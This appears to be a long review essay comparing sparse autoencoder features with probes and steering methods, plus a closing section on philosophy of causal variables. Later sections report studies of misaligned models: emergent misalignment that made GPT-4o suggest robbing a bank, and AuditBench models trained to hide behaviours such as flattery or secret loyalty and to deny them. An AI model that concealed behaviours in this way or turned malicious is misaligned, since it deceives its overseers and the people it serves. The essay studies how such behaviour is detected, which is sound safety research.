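| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for each method. The features clearly reflect something the networks learned, and together they capture most of the board state, but few squares have a feature of their own. A feature that is never wrong when active and has an F1 of 0.5 catches only a third of the cases, so a fact such as "knight on f3" is probably spread over several features, each active in some of the positions where it is true. A trained probe is the better way to detect that knight.

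The probes were trained on labels for exactly these facts. The scoring gives an SAE no credit for features that detect anything else, such as one chess feature that detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

Du and colleagues viewed SAEs more favourably after studying their own version of Othello-GPT. They report that SAEs found more distinct features than linear probes did, but they didn't score the two methods on the same measure. They compared maps of SAE features with maps of how closely the network's neurons align with the probes. They also found features, mostly in layers 2 to 4, that predicted whether a disc was stable, meaning no later move can flip it. The results varied between two training runs, and the researchers suggest that these features may track edges and corners instead. They trained probes only for empty squares, own discs and opposing discs, so their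 results don't show whether a linear probe would have found stability just as easily.

### 500 concepts to detect and to write about

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added a second task, steering a model to work a given concept into its answers. Its 500 concepts came from the automatic descriptions of SAE features in the original Gemma Scope collection. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 short training examples and about 72 test examples. The test examples included hard cases that use a related word in a different sense.

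For detection, they measured AUC. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. These are averages over two layers each of two Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
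| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning of weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
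| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676 for steering, but the researchers tested it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

In detection, the SAE's low score comes mostly from the choice of feature. Using the labels to choose it closes about 90% of the gap to the best method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions are part of the problem, and the descriptions of the "coffee" features in the previous section show how wrong they can be. But a classifier that only counts words did about as well as the SAE feature chosen with labels, so the task can't have required much insight into the model.

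For steering, SAE features chosen using labels did slightly worse than those chosen by their descriptions. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Evidently, a direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it doesn't necessarily make a model write about that concept.

The supervised methods were also cheap. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to write, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. At that price, examples for all 16,000 or so concepts in one of these SAEs would cost less than $140, plus the computing needed to fit the directions. Training an SAE costs far more, but anyone can reuse a public one for free.

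### Rematches on steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the input, others promote it in the output, and few do both strongly. In Gemma 2, amplifying a layer 8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a layer 22 feature made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

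To find features of the second kind, they amplify each feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words associated with that feature become. This "output score" takes one run of the model and no labels. On the larger model in AxBench, they got these steering scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as measured by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
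| SAE, as measured by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Same, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is right relative to the first row. But their procedure scored higher than Wu and colleagues' even before they removed any features, and the filter itself raised the scores by 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed, while the other methods were scored on all 500.

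In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags, dropped those with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because the models had been trained to follow instructions. But their selection of features favours the SAEs. They show that an SAE can steer well towards concepts for which it has a good feature, but someone who needs a particular concept may find no such feature. Their method also requires labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

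Combining more features doesn't reliably help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested sets of 100 to 1,500 top-ranked features. Success rose quickly and then levelled off, and no method kept improving as the set grew.

Simpler directions still do better in other recent results. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of how well each method makes a model answer in a chosen language. The difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same difference computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

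The evidence on unlearning, which aims to remove a known topic from a model, is also mixed. In an early study, permanently suppressing SAE features worked less well than the baselines for removing knowledge about bioweapons. Newer systems do more than suppress features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one that intervenes only when a classifier flags the input, and another that uses SAE features to change the model's weights. Better results from such systems may be due to these additional steps, so a fair test would have to combine the same steps with directions learned from labels.

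### A dictionary built from labels

The tests so far compared SAEs with methods of a different form. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) instead built a dictionary from labels and used it as an upper reference for SAEs. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 small does this and found that the model relies on three attributes of the sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

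The dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Adding one direction for each attribute to the overall average approximates the activations:

a ≈ ā + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order).

Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with this dictionary in three respects.

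Two tests measured how well each dictionary approximated the activations in the relevant attention heads. The first replaced those activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. The second removed the reconstruction and checked whether the preference disappeared. SAEs trained on sentences of this type did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

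In the control test, the researchers used the label-built dictionary to change the answer from John to Mary by subtracting the direction for John and adding the direction for Mary. They allowed SAEs the same two changes, removing one feature and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same word as it did when they inserted activations from a real sentence with the new name. They also measured the size of each edit, because an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of attributes could pass by replacing the whole sentence. The simplest SAEs did much worse than the label-built dictionary. Two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, were competitive with it, especially when the researchers chose whichever features worked best for each edit and ignored what the features seemed to mean.

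For interpretation, many SAE features matched a description such as "the answer is Mary" with an F1 above 0.8. Features built from labels score 1 by definition, so this measure can't meaningfully compare the two. The researchers call this part exploratory.

The control result is the best evidence here that an SAE trained without labels can find variables about as useful as those built with labels. But it helped that the successful SAEs were trained on sentences of this one type, and that the TopK version used three active features, the same as the number of attributes. Makelov and colleagues also point out that they imposed the attributes themselves. An SAE that divided up the task in another, equally good way could have scored lower on the control test.

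### Google DeepMind's decision

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent, whether or not the model complied. The team tested the probes on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to trick a model into complying. It expected a probe with only a few SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary one because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

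Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on new data that differed from the training set. Probes with five or more sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were almost perfect on data like the training set but did worse on the new data, and single features generally did worse still. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The team said that this result alone would not have changed its plans, and also cited the 113 tasks, AxBench, the bioweapons study, and problems such as absorption and missing features. These results are not all independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the 113 tasks and the DeepMind experiment. The team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. It gave them lower priority but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour, and it later released Gemma Scope 2,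 with Matryoshka training. By December 2025, Nanda was describing a wider shift in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, from complete reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress on current models.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing is a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features with nothing missing, a probe using a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much the same about their own study, writing that even a model's "true" representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

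A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. This inference is reasonable as a claim about usefulness, but weaker as a claim about what the model represents. As the team's post says, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the probe is combining many other concepts, and the lack of a single SAE feature for harmful intent is correct.

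Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. He had worked on such a case, in which a classifier that predicted people's professions had come to rely on gender. The researchers removed the gender-related features without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. Gender was a known concept, but a probe for it would have been hard to train. Marks accepts that the case was easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

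Another commenter on the post suggested that the model may use a concept slightly different from the benchmark's "harmful intent", but one that agrees with it in nearly every case. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's concept and score higher on the benchmark, but the SAE feature could explain the model better. The commenter proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read. The 113 tasks can't show which method explains the model better, because their labels record facts about the texts and not what the model does next.

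## Which works better when nobody knows what to look for?

The tests in the previous section all began with an already named concept, such as "harmful intent". Peng and colleagues argue that this is why SAEs did badly in them. When the concept is an input, many good methods can detect it or make a model write about it. In their view, SAEs have the advantage when the concept is the output, as when researchers ask what makes people click on a headline. Researchers can't use a probe to answer that question until they have thought of a concept to train it on.

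"Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Peng and colleagues also offer a way around the faults of learned features. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. If a "protest" feature is inactive on half of the headlines about protests, the new labels will cover the ones it missed. An unreliable feature therefore does less harm as a source of ideas than as a detector. Researchers can also catch wrong suggestions this way, but they can't recover a concept that the dictionary lacks.

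The position rests mainly on two earlier studies. In one, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "it". At the end of that line, two features were already active, one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit", the word that later ended the second line. The model had evidently planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. A feature that responded to all animals would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

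The other study looked for hypotheses about what makes headlines popular. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and named the features that best predicted clicks. They compared the results with hypotheses from a prompted language model, topic models and counts of short word sequences. The SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and raters found them more helpful. The same five people wrote this study and the position paper, so it matters whether other researchers find the same advantage and whether it holds on other tasks.

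### What people prefer in a chatbot's answers

Developers train chatbots partly on human choices between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model, a network trained to predict these choices, can be accurate without revealing the reasons for them. Many earlier studies therefore picked attributes in advance, such as length, humour or sycophancy, and tested whether people preferred them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven sets of such choices without a list. For each set, they followed four steps:

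1. Turn both responses into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train an SAE on the differences, with 32 features and an average of four active per pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the attribute, and a negative value means that B does.
3. Show a language model five pairs with large values of a feature and ask what distinguishes the responses. Have a second model apply the description to 300 other pairs, and keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
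4. Estimate the feature's effect on people's choices with a logistic regression.

The regression for feature j is

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ),

where zⱼ is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and σ turns the sum into a probability. Length is a hand-picked variable. The researchers included it because people are known to favour longer answers in many datasets, and they wanted to find what else mattered. Without it, several of the learned features resembled length.

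A dictionary of 32 features is tiny for a language model SAE. Larger dictionaries gave more redundant features and hardly improved the predictions, apparently because two answers to the same prompt differ in only a few ways.

A regression on all the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Movva and colleagues report that this is 67% of the reward model's gain over chance and 84% of the gain from the full embeddings. These figures imply that the full embeddings capture about 80% of the reward model's gain (0.67 / 0.84), so more of the loss occurs before the SAE than in it. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The results therefore apply to matters of opinion and style.

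These are some of the features they found, with the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
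| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps, not advice on mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Users of LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of a response with unsafe content. Annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset instead preferred the model to deflect requests for such content. Developers often mix datasets like these, so they could be training a model on contradictory preferences.

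One check used explanations that some annotators had written for their choices. The method had no access to the explanations. For 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Many of the explanations were brief or noisy, so a much higher match rate was unlikely.

Movva and colleagues then used the refusal feature to change a reward model. They found the 1,000 LMArena examples with the largest values of this feature and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. In a safety test where guessing would be right 25% of the time, a reward model trained on the original data chose the safe response in 8.9% of cases. Trained on the swapped data, it chose the safe response in 46.2%. The paper reports this difference of about 37 percentage points as "+37%". The model's other abilities did not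 measurably change.

The learned feature located the examples that trained the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Their existence was less surprising, since an earlier study had already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe. Once someone suspects that refusals are involved, a language model can find them by reading the responses, but with the learned feature the researchers didn't have to suspect refusals first.

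### A language model that proposes the principles

A language model can also suggest what to look for. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method by Findeis and colleagues, prompts a language model with individual pairs of responses to propose principles that would explain why people chose one over the other. It then groups similar principles, has a model apply them to the data and keeps those that best fit people's choices. The method needs neither an SAE nor a list of attributes written in advance.

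In the 2025 preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten leading features or principles from each. In separate regressions that controlled for length, 43 of the SAE's 50 features were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. They also put both lists into one regression for each dataset, which shows whether one method's variables add anything to the other's. These are the numbers that remained significant:

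| Dataset | SAE features | Proposed principles |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 34 | 21 |

The language model's principles tended to be general, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". None of those for LMArena covered the preference for unsafe responses or for headings and lists, and those for Community Alignment left out sustainability. A model that reads one pair at a time would be expected to produce such principles, because it can identify a clear answer but not a pattern across thousands of pairs, such as responses that mention sustainability repeatedly losing.

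The exception is PKU-SafeRLHF, where the proposed principles did twice as well as the SAE's features. The dataset was built around safety, so a language model can probably predict what matters there. Overall, 21 of the principles still improved the regression's predictions after the SAE's features were included, and the researchers regard the two methods as complementary.

The comparison may also favour the SAE because it measures the two kinds of variable differently. A language model scores the principles by applying their wording to each pair, whereas the SAE's features seem to enter the regression with their own activations. An activation can carry information that the feature's name doesn't mention, as the scores in a leaky concept bottleneck do. Having the same language model score both lists from their wording alone would show more clearly which method had found better concepts. Counting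 significant variables also ignores how strong each effect is.

Language models can find some of the same things under a different procedure. Movva and colleagues cite another project that prompted language models, clustered their outputs and also found that many LMArena votes conflicted with safety. The failure to notice this in the comparison is therefore specific to the procedure used there. A stronger model that could read thousands of pairs and run its own regressions might close more of the gap.

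### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The concepts found in the preference data turned out to be ordinary, but a chess program that plays better than any person may use concepts that nobody has. The list that McGrath and colleagues took from Stockfish could not have revealed such concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for them in AlphaZero's activations in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and tested the results on four of the world's best players.

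The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes the method in detail. It does not use an SAE. The researchers first picked positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. When AlphaZero searches, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. For each position, the researchers compared the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along worse lines it had rejected, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v with few non-zero entries that solves

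minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

In practice, the inequality needs some margin, because v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. The direction represents something AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. A second version reverses the inequality to capture plans that avoid something. Nobody labels the positions, because the contrast comes from AlphaZero's own choices.

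Most of the directions were useless, either because they described a single position or because they stood for something already known. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
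- **Novelty.** They found the main directions of variation in the activations for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could rebuild v better than the same number of human ones, however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters. "Novel" here means poorly represented in human games, so a grandmaster may already understand an idea that counts as novel.

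The four players had all held a world championship title. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
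| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors, which is some evidence of learning, but not much.

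It is harder to tell what the players learned. They may have started to look for stranger moves after seeing how AlphaZero plays. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who already look for unusual ideas. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero included random positions as a comparison. A group of players who studied random AlphaZero games would have provided a similar check, but it would have been hard to recruit because there are few world champions.

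In a puzzle for one concept the search found, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, so that Black would chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. With the pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, but would otherwise be losing. Another puzzle for the same concept involves an odd-looking pawn sacrifice near White's own king. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, and he described one of the ideas as "not natural".

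The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They drew a graph of how the discovered concept relates to hand-labelled ones and found a link to Stockfish's score for space. A direction that nobody can name can therefore be useful for choosing training puzzles, but it is much less useful as an input to a written explanation, because a reader could not tell whether a new position has the property.

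### Finding what changed in a misbehaving model

Learned features have also suggested causes for behaviour that puzzled researchers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to investigate hallucination, in which a language model states false information as fact. The researchers found features that distinguish names the model recognises from names it does not, such as those of an obscure athlete or film. Changing these features affected whether the chat model refused to answer, even though the SAEs were trained on the model before its chat training. The features also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. A researcher who started with a list of concepts might have looked for one such as "this statement is false" and missed the earlier question of whether the model knows the name, although anyone can now train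 a probe on familiar and unfamiliar names.

Further training on insecure code, or on bad advice about a single subject, can make a language model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Nothing about cars explains that answer, so OpenAI's researchers had little idea from the training data which concept to test.

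Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, therefore compared the model's features before and after the extra training:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training data.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through both versions of the model and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
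3. They strengthened each of 1,000 leading candidates in the original model, and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
4. They interpreted these 10 by reading the texts that activated them most.

The most influential feature represents what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. In some cases, its activation revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. It ranked only tenth by increase in activation, so a comparison of averages alone would have put nine less influential features ahead of it.

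Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", or DAN, the name of a well-known jailbreak. Someone who read this text might have guessed that the model was playing a character, without using an SAE. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, so the clue was available only for some models.

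Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. However, they conclude that text with the right meaning isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, is also important. Labelling the features "villain" therefore describes what they respond to, but leaves out part of what makes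 the training data harmful.

### An audit in which other tools did better

These successes don't show how often learned features help, because people write papers about the searches that worked. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct.

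The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. With 16 investigations of each model, every success rate is an average over 896 attempts:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A language model writes many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A language model writes many prompts that make the audited model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
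| A language model writes many first words for the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools used a second language model to come up with varied prompts, and did not look inside the model being studied. When the agent used the same techniques without the second model, the results were about the same as with ordinary chat.

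By Peng and colleagues' account, SAEs should have suited this task because the agent did not know which behaviour to look for. One likely reason for the difference is that the agent had no criterion for selecting features. In the headline study, researchers could pick the features that predicted clicks, and Wang and colleagues could pick those that rose after the extra training. AuditBench's SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active features at each token, after removing positions where the features had no common theme. Such a list mostly reflects the prompt's topic, and a model with a secret loyalty may show no trace of it unless the prompt brings up the subject. Comparing the model with the original Llama would have been closer to the method that worked on GPT-4o.

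Another reason is how the agent uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the agent's guesses. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, could not distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable model might get more from the same features.

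The way the hidden behaviours were created also favoured some tools. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Plain-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the document-trained models, presumably because they could reproduce parts of those documents. It helped much less on the conversation-trained models, and most of that benefit disappeared for those with the stronger training against confessing. A model that developed an unwanted behaviour by accident would have no such documents to reproduce. Even so, an investigator studying these models would have done better working on prompts than on SAE features.

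### When the discovered feature is really something else

A search for features that predict an outcome finds correlations, and the feature it returns may not be the one that matters. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a language model's activations for 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They then kept the features that best distinguished the two groups. On these features, the groups formed clean clusters, with a separation score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On all the features, the score was 0.005.

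The researchers conclude that the features separated good solutions from bad ones mostly by tracking whether a solution was complete. A final answer in the required box appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the good ones were also much longer. A classifier that used only length, the presence of the box and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached an AUC of 0.70, and one based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The researchers' conclusion may be too specific, because the word-based classifier did just as well after they removed the words and symbols that mark a final answer, so the groups must differ in other vocabulary too. The experiment was small, but the word-frequency test takes seconds and could have kept someone from wrongly reporting a "reasoning feature".

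Searching through more features makes such mistakes more likely. If none of 16,384 features had anything to do with the outcome, about 819 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. With the 32 features that Movva and colleagues used, the expected number is 1.6. A stricter threshold helps, and so does testing the chosen features on data that wasn't used to choose them. Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the separation on the same solutions they had used to select the features.

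Researchers can further check a discovered feature by building a detector for it by hand. They take the feature's name, have a person or a language model apply it to new examples, and repeat the analysis with these labels in place of the feature's activations. If an effect disappears under the new labels, either the name was wrong or the original finding was a fluke. Movva and colleagues used this method to compare preferences between datasets, with a language model judging 10,000 pairs in each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A name can be imprecise even when the effect is real. The refusal feature occurs in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model that looked for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%.

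Accurate labels don't show why people chose as they did. The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects people rejecting irrelevant answers, not hostility to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A perfect detector for "emphasises sustainability" would show the same penalty, because it would flag the same responses.

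That doesn't matter for some purposes. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, whatever the annotators' reasons, and a developer would want to know about it. To find out what the annotators objected to, researchers would have to separate sustainability from relevance. They could label relevance as well and add it to the regression, or change only the mention of sustainability in some responses and ask people to choose again.

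## How should variables be chosen, and how can one tell that they limit an explanation?

Sustainability and relevance are alternative variables for describing the same choices, and a good fit doesn't show which to use. This problem is older than machine learning. Psychologists, for example, have to decide whether to treat intelligence as one quantity or several, and their conclusions about its causes can depend on the answer. According to *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), no set of variables is uniquely correct. Some choices are still worse than others, because they lead to inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions about observations and the effects of interventions.

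In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward argued that researchers can judge variables by how well they serve a goal, in this case causal explanation. Once researchers have settled on the goal, the system they are studying determines which variables serve it, whatever their personal preferences. Woodward is an interventionist. On this view, X causes Y if someone could change Y by changing X, without affecting Y by any other route. His main criteria are roughly these:

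- Setting the variable to a value should have a definite effect on the outcome.
- It should be possible to set one variable without automatically setting another.
- The relationships between variables should be stable, so that they still hold when circumstances change.
- The relationships should be sparse, so that most variables don't affect most others.
- A cause should contain enough detail to account for its effect, and no more.
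- Other things being equal, people should be able to measure and manipulate the variables in practice.

Several variables from earlier sections do badly on one of these criteria. Stockfish's scores for "threats" and "king safety" overlap, so they are hard to change separately. The "living rooms" feature isn't stable across languages. In Othello, "black" and "white" give less sparse rules than "mine" and "yours".

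### A sum with no single effect

Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes an imaginary trial of total cholesterol. One group of patients keeps a high level through diet, another keeps a medium level, and the second group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This result does not by itself show that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease, because the total has two main components, LDL, which promotes the disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can consist of a lot of LDL and little HDL, or of moderate amounts of both, and the risks differ. The result therefore depends on which diet the researchers used, even if the trial has no confounding and no random error.

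Some invented numbers show how this works. Let L and H be a person's LDL and HDL, measured from the average. Let the risk score be R = L − H and the total T = L + H. If a treatment raises T by one unit, and a share s of the rise is LDL, then

change in R = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

A diet that adds only LDL raises the risk score by 1, one that adds only HDL lowers it by 1, and an even mixture leaves it unchanged. If L and H vary independently in the population, with variances of 4 and 1, the best linear formula for predicting R from T gives T a weight of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. That is the effect at s = 0.8, the average mixture behind the differences between people. The weight predicts a treatment's effect only if the treatment uses the same mixture.

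Total cholesterol explains only 36% of the variance in risk here, so a fidelity score would give at least some sign of the problem. But if everyone's LDL were four times their HDL, risk would equal exactly 0.6 times total cholesterol and the fit would be perfect, even though raising HDL alone would still lower the risk while raising total cholesterol.

Total cholesterol may be a good variable for a different question. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* points out that some other disease might depend only on the total. Every way of setting the total to a given level would then have the same effect on that disease, so researchers studying it would not need to know the components.

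Researchers disagree about how much ambiguity matters. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* discusses an argument by Hernán and Taubman that obesity has no single effect on mortality, since the effect depends on whether people change their weight through diet or exercise. The paper replies that the effect is defined by a hypothetical intervention that does the minimum needed to set the level of obesity, so it doesn't depend on how people change their weight. This definition helps when one intervention is clearly the smallest, but not with cholesterol, where raising LDL by one unit and raising HDL by one unit seem equally small.

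### How much detail?

Suppose that someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red and then shows it a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was red" is a better explanation than "It pecked because the card was scarlet", which wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson card. Woodward calls this virtue proportionality. A proportional explanation accurately conveys when the outcome would have been different and draws no distinctions that don't affect the outcome.

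Some AlphaZero activations respond to either a bishop or a queen. Calling one of them a bishop detector is too specific, since it would stay active if a queen replaced the bishop. The proportionate description is "a piece that moves diagonally".

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't pick out the right level of detail. Interventionists allow a variable to have any two values, such as "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable tracks the pecking perfectly, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red or not red". One could fix this by requiring the variable to cover every circumstance that would make the pigeon peck. But if the pigeon also pecks when tickled or offered food, the best explanation under this rule is that it saw something red, was tickled,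 or was offered food. Almost any event could come about in many ways, so the rule leads to nearly empty explanations. Franklin-Hall also tries adding stability, finds that it doesn't help, and concludes that interventionists need stricter limits on what counts as a good variable.

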